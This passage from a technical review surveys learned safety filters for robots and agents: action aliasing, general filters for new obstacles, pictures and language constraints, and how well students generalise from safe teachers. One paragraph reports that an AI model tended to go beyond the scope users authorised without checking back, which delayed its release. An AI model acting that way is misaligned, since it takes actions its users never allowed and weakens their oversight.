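Oh and colleagues' experiments don't test their recommendation to reuse one filter for many tasks. The robot received 72 sensor readings on Goal and 40 on Circle, and the two tasks had different margin functions, so one network couldn't have served both without changes. They also tuned the value-based filter separately for each task by trying several thresholds and keeping the one with the highest return and fewest violations, which was 0.4 on Goal and 0.1 on Circle. The margin is a distance in metres, so these thresholds correspond to roughly 40 and 10 centimetres of predicted clearance.

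The setting was also favourable to the rollout-based filter. The walls and pillars never moved, so a robot that had stopped was safe for as long as it stayed there. The fallback policy had learned to slow down or turn on the spot near obstacles, and once the robot was almost still, a second policy held it there. The filter had 100 simulated steps to bring the robot to a stop. A car on a motorway or a robot in mid-stride can't make itself safe by stopping, and a pedestrian might walk into a stationary robot. The theorem can cover moving obstacles if the state includes their positions and speeds, but the designer would need a different safe end state and a model of how the obstacles move. On real hardware, errors in that model could also undermine the guarantee.

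### When many proposals become one action

Even a filter that allows every safe action can make a task harder to learn. *Safe Reinforcement Learning using Action Projection* (Markgraf, Sawant and colleagues, 2026) studies filters that replace an unsafe action with the closest safe one. Suppose the highest safe speed in some state is 1 and the best speed for the task is 0.5. If the agent proposes 3 or 2.9, the filter reduces the speed to 1. Both proposals earn the same reward, so the agent can't learn from comparing them that a lower speed would be better.

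Markgraf and colleagues call this *action aliasing*. Many algorithms improve a policy by following the slope of a learned value function, which estimates the return after each action. Aliasing makes this function flat beyond the edge of the safe set, so the algorithm has no slope to follow back inside. If actions have several dimensions, the agent can still learn to move along the edge, but not towards it.

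This doesn't contradict Oh and colleagues' theorem, which concerns the best policy and assumes an algorithm that can find it, because aliasing affects the search for that policy. Oh and colleagues' filters work differently but probably have a similar problem, because in any given state they replace every rejected action with the same fallback action.

A designer can treat the filter as part of the environment, as Oh and colleagues do, or make it the policy's final layer and calculate how changes in the proposed action affect the filter's output. Markgraf and colleagues prove that the best possible return is the same either way. For algorithms that sample actions from the policy and learn only the value of states, such as A2C, the training updates are also identical.

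Whether the filter is part of the policy or the environment does matter for algorithms with deterministic policies, such as TD3. If it is part of the policy, the slope towards the edge is always exactly zero. If it is part of the environment, TD3 has to learn the value function from data, and small errors can leave a slope where there should be none, which can make learning easier.

The simplest remedy is a penalty on overrides, which subtracts

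w × (proposed action − executed action)²

from the reward. With w = 0.5, a proposal of 3 that becomes 1 costs the agent 2 points, while a proposal of 2 costs it 0.5. The agent now has a reason to move its proposals towards the safe set. When the filter is part of the policy, a designer can add the same term directly to the policy's training loss. This *per-sample loss* can bring proposals only as far as the edge of the safe set. Markgraf and colleagues propose a *penalty critic* instead, a second network that predicts the total of all future penalties. It can guide the agent away from situations that lead to later overrides, and so into the interior of the safe set.

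Markgraf and colleagues tested these remedies on four simulated tasks: balancing a pendulum, stabilising a quadrotor, steering around obstacles to a goal, and managing a building's battery and heat pump. Each result comes from seven training runs. The table gives TD3's average returns, where values closer to zero are better. For each remedy, it shows the best return among four weights from 0.1 to 2.

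| Task | Filter in environment: no remedy | Filter in environment: penalty | Filter in policy: no remedy | Filter in policy: per-sample loss | Filter in policy: penalty critic |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pendulum | −11.5 | −13.2 | −10.5 | −8.1 | −7.5 |
| Quadrotor | −49.4 | −42.8 | −66.3 | −49.3 | −44.3 |
| Navigation | −34.2 | −32.7 | −51.3 | −26.1 | −31.0 |
| Energy management | −16.1 | −18.7 | −26.5 | −13.6 | −12.6 |

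Building the filter into the policy without a remedy gave much worse returns on three of the four tasks, partly because several training runs failed to converge. Both remedies improved the average return on every task. Many of the differences are small compared with the spread between runs, which was about 20 points for most of the navigation results. In statistical tests, at least one of the improved versions always matched or beat a penalty with the filter in the environment. However, building the filter into the policy took about 4 to 12 times as much computing time.

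Aliasing can have a much larger effect with A2C. On the pendulum, A2C's average return was −177 without a remedy and about −7 with the best per-sample loss. The filter was the same in both cases, so the poor result came from learning, not over-caution. These experiments include no results for an agent trained under a task-specific constraint, so they don't show whether a filter with the best remedy could match one.

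Penalising overrides shouldn't reduce the best possible return, because the agent can avoid the penalty by proposing the safe action itself. In practice, the penalty sometimes made the agent perform worse. In energy management, every penalty weight lowered TD3's return when the filter was in the environment, although weights of 1 and 2 eliminated overrides in testing. In navigation, a weight of 2 reduced A2C's return from −19.5 to −56.1 and increased overrides from 57 to 100 per episode. Markgraf and colleagues attribute the difficulty to a conflict between safety and the task, because an obstacle always stands between the robot and its goal.

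The penalty also reintroduces a weight that depends on the task. With the filter in the environment, TD3 did best on the quadrotor with a weight of 2. On the pendulum, where the filter had rarely intervened without a penalty, the same weight lowered TD3's return from −11.5 to −45.5.

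## Can one filter serve many constraints and environments?

Oh and colleagues' theorem lets a designer reuse one filter for any number of tasks, as long as the dynamics and the failure set stay the same. Outside a laboratory, both change often. An oily floor changes how a robot moves, a box left in a corridor adds new collision states to the failure set, and a user may decide that the robot must keep away from the wine bottle as well as the milk. To avoid building a new filter each time, researchers have given the filter a description of the current conditions as an extra input. These general filters perform almost as well as specialised ones when the designer can model the physical change, such as a road with less grip. When users state the constraint in words, the results are mixed, and both kinds of filter still allow many violations.

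### New obstacles and slippery floors

In *One Filter to Deploy Them All*, Lin, Peng and Bansal (2024) built a filter for four-legged robots that works with different walking policies, obstacles and surfaces. Its model leaves out the legs and represents the robot as a point with a position and a heading. A planner chooses a forward speed and a turning rate, and a separate walking policy converts these commands into leg movements. The filter treats any error in the model, such as one caused by a slipping foot, as a *disturbance*, and allows for the worst disturbance within a certain bound.

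Lin and colleagues generated 1,000 random floor plans, each with 1 to 10 round obstacles and a random disturbance bound. Since the model has only three state variables, they could calculate the reachability value directly on a grid of 600,000 points. They then trained a neural network to predict these values from the robot's position, a laser scan of its surroundings and the disturbance bound. When the robot meets a new obstacle, the scan changes and the network predicts a new value without retraining.

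The robot estimates the disturbance bound from its recent movements. If the model predicts an advance of 2 metres in two seconds and the robot advances only 1.6 metres, the disturbance is 0.4/2 = 0.2 metres per second. The bound is the average of the recent estimates, excluding the most extreme, plus two standard deviations. The bound grows on a slippery floor, so the filter intervenes earlier there. To allow for errors in the network, the filter also intervenes when the predicted value falls to 0.49 metres instead of zero. On validation data, the network overestimated the value by more than 0.49 metres at most 1% of the time.

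In simulation, the robot had to cross a space with four random obstacles while its load and the floor's friction varied. One of the controllers came from Agile But Safe (ABS), an earlier system with a filter made for its own running policy. Each result in the table comes from 100 trials, with speeds averaged over successful runs.

| Controller | Filter | Reached the goal | Collided | Speed (m/s) |
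|---|---|---|---|---|
| ABS running policy | None | 75% | 25% | 2.10 |
| ABS running policy | ABS's own | 80% | 20% | 2.03 |
| ABS running policy | General | 91% | 9% | 1.22 |
| Planner that avoids obstacles | None | 72% | 28% | 1.36 |
| Planner that avoids obstacles | General | 100% | 0% | 0.97 |
| Planner that heads straight for the goal | None | 20% | 80% | 1.70 |
| Planner that heads straight for the goal | General | 91% | 8% | 1.04 |

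On the ABS policy, the general filter was safer than ABS's own specialised filter, but it slowed the robot by about 40% and was active 59% of the time, compared with 3% for the specialised filter. A version of the general filter without the 0.49-metre margin is a fairer comparison because it was about as safe as ABS, with collisions in 19% of trials. The robot moved more slowly with this version than with ABS's filter, averaging 1.70 metres per second compared with 2.03.

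The disturbance estimate proved essential. Without it, the ABS running policy collided in 35% of trials, more often than with no filter at all.

Lin and colleagues then tested five controllers on a real robot in a maze, with ten runs each. On a normal floor, the general filter raised the number of successful runs from 19 to 47 out of 50. With an oil-soaked tarpaulin in front of the first obstacle, it raised the number from 2 to 40, although nine runs still ended in a collision. The ABS policy with its own filter succeeded in 9 of 10 runs on the normal floor but only 2 of 10 on the oil. With the general filter, it succeeded in all 10 runs on the normal floor and 8 of 10 on the oil.

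The filter needed adjusting for narrow corridors, where Lin and colleagues removed the safety margin and discarded all laser readings outside a 90-degree cone in front of the robot. They suspect that the scans there differed too much from those in training, which had sparse obstacles and no walls. The disturbance estimate also lags behind changes in conditions, so a robot that steps onto ice may hit something before the bound grows.

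### Later filters for moving robots

Several filters from 2026 also take sensor readings as input. *SAFTER* (2026) describes one for a four-legged robot. The filter uses the current laser scan and recent commands but not the goal's position, so its check doesn't depend on where the task is taking the robot. The filters in *Learning Reachability-Based Safety Representations for Real-Time Robot Navigation* (2026) succeeded at least as often as the planners and hand-designed geometric filters they were compared with. Their main limitation is that they treat the surroundings as static. A later version of the method uses each obstacle's position relative to the robot, so one calculation covers all moving obstacles of the same type.

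Sahin, Yazoglu and colleagues (2026) provide the best evidence that a general filter can match specialised ones. In *Context-Conditioned Hamilton–Jacobi Reachability for Adaptive Safety Filtering*, they trained one network to keep a car between the edges of a track. Its inputs include the shape of the next 254 metres of track and the grip of the road. A filter that assumes too much grip will allow speeds too high for the car to stay on the track, while one that always assumes very little will slow the car unnecessarily.

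In simulation, the general filter kept the car on the track at every level of grip tested, on 11 track shapes that were absent from training. Its intervention rate was within 1.2 percentage points of the rates of filters built for each of those tracks, and average speeds differed by at most 0.09 metres per second. The general filter also kept a full-size car within the boundaries in every session, including when a professional driver deliberately approached the edge.

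Sahin and colleagues measure the distance to the boundary from the car's centre of gravity, so a wheel could cross the line without counting as a failure. The filter also requires a value for the grip as an input. It could be reused on new tracks because a physical model described how track shape and grip affect the car, and because training covered the whole range of grip used in the tests. Such a model is harder to provide for an object like a bag of sweets.

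### Failures that are easier to recognise than to define

A person can easily see that a robot has spilled something, but it's hard to write a formula for a spill in terms of the robot's joints and the shape of a soft bag. *Generalizing Safety Beyond Collision-Avoidance via Latent-Space Reachability Analysis* (Nakamura, Peters and Bajcsy, 2025) uses a learned *world model* instead. An encoder compresses camera images into a list of numbers, called the latent state, and a second network predicts the next latent state after each action. People label images as safe or failed, and a classifier learns to give failed states a negative score.

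The filter then learns from action sequences simulated in the world model, using the discounted reachability equation with the classifier's score in place of a distance.

In one simulated test, a robot arm had to lift a green block from between two red ones without toppling them. During one unsafe sequence of actions, the classifier detected a failure only at step 28, when the red blocks had fallen over. The reachability value was already negative at step 14, when the red blocks began to tip.

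Nakamura and colleagues had trained the arm's policy with a penalty for toppling blocks and tuned the penalty's weight. Without a filter, the arm toppled a block in 18 of 50 trials and lifted the green block safely in the other 32. With the latent filter, it toppled a block in 10 trials and succeeded in 40. A safety critic like the one Srinivasan and colleagues proposed, trained in the same world model, was much more sensitive to its threshold than the latent filter. Lowering the critic's threshold from 0.1 to 0.05 reduced violations from 14 to 11 but also reduced successes from 34 to 4, because the arm usually failed to finish. The trials give a useful comparison with a task-specific penalty, though the filter was added to the penalty rather than replacing it.

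Nakamura and colleagues next trained a filter to stop a real robot arm from spilling an open bag of Skittles. The training data contained 1,300 recorded attempts, including 150 deliberate spills. The same filter worked with a human operator and two learned policies. It reduced a poor policy's spills from 11 to 4 in 15 runs, and three of those four involved a single sweet. The filter didn't interfere with a good policy, which spilled one sweet in 15 runs both with and without it.

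The filter had trained only with a red Skittles bag on a wooden table. To test it in new conditions, Nakamura and colleagues replayed a recorded movement known to cause a spill. The filter prevented the spill with green and purple Skittles bags, and with a black cloth on the table. But it didn't stop the arm from lifting bags of three kinds of M&M's, and the classic and peanut varieties spilled. The filter began to intervene before the classic bag spilled but couldn't prevent it.

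M&M's bags are stiffer and more papery than Skittles bags. Nakamura and colleagues suggest that the encoder, trained on a large set of images, recognised the similarity between the bags, but that the world model couldn't predict how the stiffer ones would move. The green and purple bags changed only how the scene looked, whereas the M&M's bags also changed its dynamics. A latent filter can therefore still work when an object looks different but fail when it behaves differently.

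### A picture of what to avoid

Nakamura and colleagues' filter also has to be recomputed for each new constraint. *AnySafe* (Agrawal, Seo and colleagues, 2025) lets the user provide a picture of the outcome to avoid, such as sweets in a particular corner of a table. The filter counts a latent state as a failure if it is similar enough to the picture. During training, any image in the world model's data could serve as the forbidden outcome, so one network learned to handle many constraints.

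In a simulated driving test, Agrawal and colleagues compared this filter with one trained for a single obstacle in the centre. Among starting states where safety was possible, the general filter's fallback policy kept the car safe in 92.4%, and the specialised filter's in 90.8%. The general filter was slightly less accurate at classifying states as safe or unsafe, with a balanced accuracy of 94.2% compared with 96.5%. The results were close even though the general filter was tested on 50 different constraints and the specialised one only on its own.

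On a real arm that swept sweets across a table, the general filter also protected a region between two others. None of three specialised filters treated that region as forbidden. Nobody had trained a specialised filter for it, so the result shows that a general filter is convenient, but not how well it works on a familiar constraint. The method can adapt only to outcomes that appear in the world model's training images.

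### Constraints stated in words

Telling a robot "avoid the wine bottle" would be easier still. In *Towards General Language-Conditioned Latent Safety Filters*, Tabbara, Yang and Sibai (2026) trained one filter to follow such instructions and compared it with separate filters for each constraint. The filter's critic receives the instruction, two camera images and the position of the arm, all encoded by a vision-language model originally trained to control robots. The critic estimates how safe each proposed action is under that instruction. If the estimate is too low, the filter samples alternatives and, from those that pass the check, chooses the one closest to the original action.

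Tabbara and colleagues used three kinds of simulated task. In *Safe Grab*, the arm moves a block to a goal without touching one or two named objects, chosen from a milk box, a wine bottle and a black book. In *Safe Wipe*, it cleans a dirty patch while avoiding the same kinds of objects. In *Stack Blocks*, it stacks three or four coloured blocks in a given order, and the instruction names the block to grasp next. The arm follows a fixed script that ignores these instructions.

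The specialised approach uses one filter per object or block. If an instruction names two objects, the filters for both check each action, and if both reject it, the one with the lower safety estimate supplies the replacement. The table compares this approach with the general filter on 50 scenes per task. Each cell gives the specialised filters' result first, then the general filter's, in per cent. With *full state*, the filter receives the exact positions of all objects, while with *vision* it receives only images and words.

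| Task and input | Success | Collisions | Correct order | Interventions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Safe Grab, full state | 62 / 60 | 48 / 46 | – | 17.7 / 8.8 |
| Safe Grab, vision | 54 / 40 | 56 / 46 | – | 18.6 / 18.4 |
| Safe Wipe, full state | 14.9 / 8.6 | 18 / 48 | – | 20.4 / 19.4 |
| Safe Wipe, vision | 6.4 / 6.4 | 58 / 72 | – | 17.9 / 12.5 |
| Three blocks, full state | 28 / 48 | – | 80 / 82 | 16.2 / 18.6 |
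| Three blocks, vision | 34 / 52 | – | 74 / 80 | 39.6 / 31.6 |
| Four blocks, full state | 18 / 14 | – | 92 / 94 | 28.3 / 32.7 |
| Four blocks, vision | 2 / 0 | – | 50 / 64 | 72.4 / 68.8 |

In Safe Grab, *success* means the block reaches the goal. In Stack Blocks, it means the whole stack is in the right order, and in Safe Wipe, it is the share of the dirt the arm removes. *Collisions* is the share of episodes in which the robot hits a named object. An episode has the *correct order* if the arm grasps at least one block and every block it grasps is the right one at that moment. *Interventions* is the average share of time steps at which the filter overrides the script. A Safe Grab episode can succeed even if the arm hits the wine bottle on the way. Without a filter, the arm succeeded every time but collided in 76% of episodes.

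On Safe Grab with vision, the general filter had fewer collisions (46% against 56%) but fewer successes (40% against 54%), so which filter is better depends on how much a collision matters. With only 50 scenes, the ten-point difference in collisions is five episodes, which could easily be chance. The general filter's strongest result on avoiding objects came with full state, where it intervened half as often, and success and collisions differed by one episode each.

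On Safe Wipe with full state, the specialised filters were clearly better. They had collisions in 18% of episodes, compared with 48% for the general filter, and the arm removed more dirt. Both kinds of filter had the exact position of every object and intervened at almost the same rate, so the difference can't be due to poor vision or less frequent intervention. The general filter may have intervened too late or in the wrong direction, or its training run may have gone badly. Tabbara and colleagues list only one training seed, so the gap could be partly due to luck.

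The general filter did best on Stack Blocks, with a higher share of correct orders in all four comparisons. Tabbara and colleagues suggest this is because the constraints differ only in the block they name, so practice with one block helps with the others. But "grasp the red cube" is closer to a task step than a safety rule. In training, the arm counted as failing whenever it was not above the named block, which taught the filter to steer the arm there. With four blocks and vision, the filter was in control about 70% of the time. The stacking results therefore show that one filter can follow several related instructions, but are weaker evidence that it can prevent several kinds of harm.

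The filters also greatly reduced task performance. In Safe Wipe, the script removed 62% of the dirt without a filter and at most 15% with one, because the arm often jittered in front of an obstacle while the script kept sending it in the same direction. Oh and colleagues' theorem doesn't apply here, since these filters are far from perfect and the script can't learn a detour. An agent trained with the filter might have lost much less performance.

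Training one filter took three to five days on a powerful graphics processor. If each specialised filter needed that long, the three for Safe Grab would take 9 to 15 days, and each additional object would add another three to five. The general filter needed one training run for all the objects.

### Objects and colours the filter had never seen

A general filter could reject every movement near any object and still appear to follow the instruction. To check for this, Tabbara and colleagues put two objects in each scene, named only one as an obstacle, and had the script move the arm towards each object in turn. A good filter should let the arm touch the other object but not the named one. They ran the test with familiar objects and again with a moka pot, a yellow book and a white box, which the filter had not seen in training. For Stack Blocks, they replaced two of the colours with yellow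 and purple. These results are all from the general filter with vision.

| Measure | Familiar | Unseen |
|---|---|---|
| Safe Grab: touches the object not named (higher is better) | 74% | 60% |
| Safe Grab: hits the named object (lower is better) | 26% | 52% |
| Safe Wipe: touches the object not named (higher is better) | 56% | 70% |
| Safe Wipe: hits the named object (lower is better) | 38% | 56% |
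| Three blocks: correct order | 80% | 82% |
| Four blocks: correct order | 64% | 44% |

With familiar objects in Safe Grab, the filter clearly distinguished between the two objects, with a gap of 48 points. With unseen objects, the gap shrank to 8 points, so naming an object gave it little extra protection. In Safe Wipe, the gap was already small with familiar objects, at 18 points, and fell only to 14 with unseen ones, but the filter allowed more contact with both objects.

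New colours caused no problems with three blocks, probably because the filter only had to connect a new colour word with a cube of the usual size and shape. The encoder had very likely already learned those colours from its own training data. A moka pot has a new name, appearance and shape, so the filter must also infer how much room it needs. Another test with three blocks supports this explanation. When cylinders in unseen colours replaced two of the cubes, the share of correct orders fell from 82% to 72%. The share was 62% when the two objects had the same colour and differed only in shape.

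All of these unseen constraints had the same form as those in training, either "avoid" an object or "grasp" a block. Tabbara and colleagues acknowledge that the filter can't yet handle a new type of constraint, such as a rule against spilling.

### What the filter needs besides a sentence

A user can state the constraint in words, but training the filter still requires a formula for failure. For Safe Grab and Safe Wipe, the formula was the arm's distance from the named object, which the simulator supplied, minus a minimum distance that Tabbara and colleagues chose. They tested whether vision-language models could judge failures instead. The best of eleven models, Gemini Robotics-ER 1.6, correctly classified 95% of safe images but recognised only 56% of failures. Several others labelled almost every image as safe, which would be a dangerous bias in a filter's training data.

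The filter also often failed to distinguish contact from overlap in the camera image, where the arm or an obstacle was simply behind the other. It averages the 968 parts of the encoder's output into one, which may discard information about position. Keeping the parts separate until a trained layer combined them let the arm touch the unnamed object in Safe Grab 84% of the time, up from 74%, with no more collisions. In Safe Wipe, however, collisions with the named object rose from 38% to 64%. The change would also increase the memory needed for training data from about 0.8 to 740 gigabytes.

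Finally, the method in its present form is too slow for a real arm. The controller needs a new action every 50 milliseconds, but sampling and checking the alternatives takes about 220 milliseconds, so the simulator was paused until each action was ready. Using the fallback policy's action directly takes only 43 milliseconds, but it reduced success from 52% to 33% with three blocks and vision.

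## When does safe behaviour depend on the task?

When every task forbids the same things, one safety rule can serve them all without reducing the reward an agent can earn. A single rule works less well when an action that is harmless in one task is harmful in another. Even when the rule stays the same, the way to follow it can depend on the task. For example, a drone flying to a new destination needs a new route around the same obstacles. Slutzky and colleagues found that agents copying a safe teacher made much larger errors on unseen tasks than agents copying a teacher that ignored safety, and they argue that this difficulty is partly inherent in safety. However, they measured how closely the agents copied their teachers, not how much harm the agents caused.

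### One rule for two tasks

Suppose an agent has to choose one of three actions, which are worth different amounts in two tasks.

| Action | Task 1 | Task 2 |
|---|---|---|
| x | 10 | 12, but forbidden |
| y | 7 | 6 |
| z | 12, but forbidden | 10 |

With a separate rule for each task, the agent takes x on task 1 and z on task 2, and earns a reward of 10 on each. A shared rule that is safe for both tasks can allow only y, which earns 7 on task 1 and 6 on task 2. If the shared rule allows all three actions, the agent earns 12 on each task, but it does so by taking z on task 1 and x on task 2, which those tasks forbid. A rule that allows only x and y is safe on task 1 but not on task 2, where the agent will still take x. If a third task forbade y, a safe shared rule could not allow any action.

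A shared penalty has the same problem. If the penalties for x and z are p and q, the agent prefers x to z on task 1 only if 10 − p is greater than 12 − q, so q must exceed p by more than 2. On task 2 it prefers z to x only if p exceeds q by more than 2. No values of p and q satisfy both conditions.

The loss comes from differences in what the tasks forbid, not from differences in their rewards. If both tasks forbid only z, a shared rule against z loses no reward. The agent takes x and earns 10 on task 1 and 12 on task 2, as it would under separate rules. Even when the tasks' rules conflict, a shared rule can lose nothing if the tasks have a good action in common. If y were worth 10 on both tasks, the cautious shared rule would earn as much as two separate ones.

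The scope a user authorises for a software agent varies from task to task. Rai (2026) reports in *OpenAI shelves next-gen GPT-6.1 Astra model release over safety concerns* that OpenAI dropped GPT-6.1 Astra's planned October launch partly because the model tended to go beyond that scope without checking back. According to Digital Trends' *OpenAI pulls the plug on GPT-6.1 Astra launch after safety tests*, the model had also become less likely to leave a task unfinished, and OpenAI's head of safety systems said it remains difficult to keep an agent within scope while letting it push through obstacles.

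One remedy is to make the rule depend on the task, allowing x and y on task 1, and y and z on task 2. This works for tasks that somebody has thought about in advance. For a new task, either a person has to write another rule or the agent has to work out from the task's description what behaviour is safe.

### Copying a safe teacher

Slutzky and colleagues study agents that have to work out for themselves how safe behaviour depends on the task. A *student* receives a description of the task and learns to copy a *teacher* on a set of training tasks, then has to behave as the teacher would on tasks it has never seen. One student copies a safe teacher, and another copies a teacher that pursues the task and ignores safety.

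Safety can mean two things in these experiments. *Risk avoidance* means staying out of a set of banned states, much like the failure set of a safety filter. *Risk handling* means still doing the task well when something goes wrong, such as a gust of wind or a phishing message.

The main measure is *imitation error*, the difference between what the student does and what the teacher would do in the same situation. Slutzky and colleagues chose it because safety requirements can change how much reward is available. A safe student might get less reward than an unsafe one simply because its teacher takes longer routes, even if it learned equally well.

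### A problem simple enough to solve

For their theory they use *linear-quadratic control*, in which the best behaviour has a known formula. A one-dimensional example is a room whose temperature is x degrees above its target. At each step a heating and cooling system makes an adjustment u, and a disturbance w, such as a draught, also has an effect. The next deviation is

x′ = Ax + Bu + Dw.

This is the linear part. If A = 0.25, a room that is 4 degrees too warm will be 1 degree too warm at the next step if the controller does nothing. The quadratic part is the reward, −Qx² − Ru², which penalises discomfort and energy use. Here the task is the number Q, which determines how much discomfort matters. In larger problems x and u are lists of numbers and A, B, D, Q and R are matrices, so Q can make an error in one variable matter more than an error in another.

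The best controller has the form u = Kx. If B = 1, K = −0.05 and the room is 4 degrees too warm, the controller cools it by 0.2 degrees. Learning every task therefore means learning how K depends on Q.

An ordinary controller maximises average reward under random disturbances with a mean of zero. A robust one maximises reward under the worst sequence of disturbances whose squares add up to no more than a fixed total, which control engineers call H∞-robustness. Random draughts partly cancel out, while those in the worst sequence reinforce each other. With A = 0.25, D = 1 and no control, random disturbances cause squared deviations that add up to about 1.07 times the squared disturbances, and the worst sequence can bring this close to 1.78. A robust controller therefore has more to gain by correcting deviations quickly, so it responds more strongly when Q gives them more weight.

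The *Lipschitz constant* is the most K can change per unit of change in Q. Suppose the most similar task in the training data is 0.05 away from the new one, and the student reuses that task's controller. The student's K is then off by at most 0.1 if the constant is 2, but could be off by as much as 1 if the constant is 20. A high constant allows larger errors between the training examples, though it doesn't prove that a relationship is hard to learn.

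In the room example, with A = 0.25 and B = R = 1, raising Q from 0 to 0.1 changes K from 0 to about −0.024 for the ordinary controller and from 0 to about −0.133 for the robust controller.

### What the theorem guarantees

The theorem compares the Lipschitz constants of the robust and ordinary controllers:

L_safe ≥ α³ / [‖A‖ (2 + 4‖B‖² ‖R⁻¹‖)] × L_unsafe.

The double bars denote the largest factor by which a matrix can stretch a vector. In one dimension, the matrix is a single number and this factor is its absolute value. α lies between 0 and 1 and is higher if the directions in which deviations persist longest, actions have the most effect and energy use is penalised least coincide. In one dimension there is only one direction, so α = 1.

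The proof has an upper bound for the ordinary controller and a lower bound for the robust one. For the upper bound, Slutzky and colleagues show that the equation behind the ordinary controller has a solution that changes only gradually as Q changes. For the lower bound, they assume that the matrices are symmetric and commute, which lets them split the problem into independent one-dimensional problems. The robust controller has an exact formula in the direction where the worst disturbance does the most damage, and the slope of that formula gives the lower bound. The theorem also assumes that deviations die out quickly enough without control and that the matrices meet a further mild condition.

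With B = R = 1 in one dimension, the guaranteed ratio is 1/(6A). The last three columns of the table are calculated from the one-dimensional formulas, and the paper does not report them.

| A | Ratio guaranteed by the theorem | L_unsafe | L_safe | Actual ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 1.67 | 0.10 | 1.11 | 11 |
| 0.25 | 0.67 | 0.27 | 1.33 | 5 |

At A = 0.25, the theorem guarantees only that the robust constant is at least two thirds of the ordinary one, which doesn't prove a gap. The actual gap in this example is fivefold. The guarantee is weak mainly because the theorem's upper bound on the ordinary constant is 1.5, while the actual value is 0.27. The theorem's conditions hold in this example for A below about 0.26, but the guaranteed ratio exceeds 1 only when A is below one sixth.

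Slutzky and colleagues emphasise that the guaranteed ratio can be arbitrarily large. In the one-dimensional case, this happens because the ordinary controller hardly depends on the task, not because the robust one becomes extremely sensitive to it. When A is close to zero, a deviation disappears almost immediately, so an ordinary controller makes only small corrections whatever Q is, while the robust constant approaches 1. A ratio of 100 would therefore not mean that the safe controller is hard to learn.

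A Lipschitz constant also depends on scale. If one controller's values are always ten times another's, its constant is ten times as large, even though a student could learn both with the same percentage error. Linking the theorem to learning therefore requires the experiments, which measure error relative to the size of the controller or action being copied.

The robust teacher is also extreme, since it optimises only for the worst case. Under the underlying theory, a designer can choose a lower level of robustness, and the controller approaches the ordinary one as that level is reduced. Many engineers would choose a level in between, where the gap is probably smaller.

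Slutzky and colleagues checked the theorem numerically by sampling thousands of tasks for each system and finding the pair with the steepest change in K. In systems with four and eight state variables, the estimated constant was consistently higher for the robust controller. This held in cases where the guaranteed ratio was below 1 and in 90 randomly generated systems that didn't have to satisfy the theorem's conditions.

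### Errors on unseen tasks

The experiments cover linear-quadratic control with ten state variables, a simulated quadcopter and a language-model agent. The scales differ between settings, so the figures can be compared only within a row. The two quadcopter rows use the same unsafe teacher.

| Setting | Safe teacher, seen tasks | Safe teacher, unseen tasks | Unsafe teacher, seen tasks | Unsafe teacher, unseen tasks |
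|---|---|---|---|---|
| Linear-quadratic, copying K itself | 1.21 | 1,265.53 | 13.21 | 14.16 |
| Linear-quadratic, copying sampled actions | 2.16 | 4,018.10 | 1.36 | 33.76 |
| Quadcopter, avoiding risk | 0.61 | 144.69 | 0.33 | 24.81 |
| Quadcopter, handling risk | 0.71 | 194.16 | 0.33 | 24.81 |
| Language-model agent | 16.48 | 25.94 | 15.77 | 16.93 |

In the first row, each student learned from 64,000 tasks and then had to predict K for 16,000 others. The figures are squared errors divided by the squared size of K, multiplied by 10,000. The safe student's error of 1,265.53 means that its predictions were typically off by about 36% of K's size, compared with about 4% for the student with the unsafe teacher. The safe student had learned its training tasks better than the unsafe one, so poor training can't explain the gap.

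This wasn't true in every version. With 20 state variables, copying the safe teacher was clearly harder even on the training tasks, where the safe student's error was 187.80, compared with 45.71 for the unsafe student.

Part of the difference may also come from how Slutzky and colleagues calculated the safe controllers. A standard solver gives the ordinary K, but the robust K requires a numerical search for the best achievable worst case. Small errors in that search would make the teacher's answers less predictable, and a student could memorise those answers without learning to predict new ones.

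These students also had many tasks to learn from. In the second row, with only 800 training tasks, the safe student's error was about three times as high as with 64,000. The two experiments differ in other ways, but the comparison suggests that error falls slowly as training tasks are added. This fits the conclusion that more training on a limited set of tasks may not be enough.

All these systems had ‖A‖ = 0.5, while the theorem's stability condition always requires ‖A‖ to be below about 0.41. The experiments therefore don't test the theorem itself, but they support its conclusion outside the range where it applies.

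### Flying around fixed obstacles

In each flight, the quadcopter had two simulated seconds to fly to a given point and hover there. Its controller received the aircraft's position, angles and speeds along with the target, and set the speeds of four rotors. Each student learned from 3,000 examples on 30 targets, and the test used 10 other targets.

To teach risk avoidance, Slutzky and colleagues placed 25 forbidden cubes at random and trained the safe teacher with a large penalty for entering them. To teach risk handling, they trained the teacher against a second network that pushed the aircraft in the most damaging direction with a force of up to 20% of its weight. The unsafe teacher simply headed for the target.

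The safe students did only slightly worse than the unsafe one on their training targets. On new targets, the error was almost six times as high with the risk-avoiding teacher and almost eight times as high with the risk-handling one.

The cubes stayed in the same places for every target, so the rule was constant, but the behaviour needed to follow it depended on the target. A slightly different target can require the aircraft to pass a cube on the other side. The student that copies a direct flight does not have to learn such changes.

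The student also wasn't given the positions of the cubes, so it had to infer them from the teacher's detours. If the route to a new target leads past a cube that none of the 30 training routes came near, the student can't know the cube is there. Constraints inferred from demonstrations have the same limitation. Some of the error might disappear if the student were given the positions, but their absence can't explain the whole result, because the risk-handling task had no cubes and an even larger error.

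### A language-model agent

The last experiment used customer relationship management (CRM) software, which keeps records of a company's customers. The student was LLaMA-3.2-1B-Instruct, a small open language model from Meta with about a billion parameters. It read each page in a simulated web browser as text and produced commands for actions such as clicking a button or filling in a field. A typical task was to create an account with a given name and email address.

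The teacher was OpenAI's much larger GPT-5.2. Its safe version had a prompt with requirements such as telling the user before saving personal information and warning the user about an invalid email address, while the unsafe version's prompt omitted those requirements.

On types of task the students had seen, their errors were 16.48 with the safe teacher and 15.77 with the unsafe one. On unseen types, they were 25.94 and 16.93. The students' ability to do the work carried over almost completely, but they were less able to do it the way the safe teacher would. The gap is larger than the combined standard deviations of the two results, which is Slutzky and colleagues' test for significance. It is about one and a half times, much smaller than the quadcopter's six or eight.

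The description of the student's prompt mentions the task, the browser pages and the earlier commands, but not the safety requirements. If the student never received them, it had to work out the company's rules from examples. Companies can usually put such rules in an agent's instructions, which might reduce the error on new tasks, and a larger model might generalise better. The experiment is good evidence that a small model can learn from examples to complete tasks more reliably than to follow safety rules, but not that every language-model agent will have the same difficulty.

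### Why a larger error isn't the same as more harm

Imitation error counts every departure from the teacher, whether or not it is dangerous. A quadcopter that leaves twice as much room around a cube as its teacher did may be safe despite a large error. The error is small if the quadcopter follows the teacher closely but clips a corner of the cube. In the CRM tasks, warning the user one step early could count as an error, even though the warning still serves its purpose.

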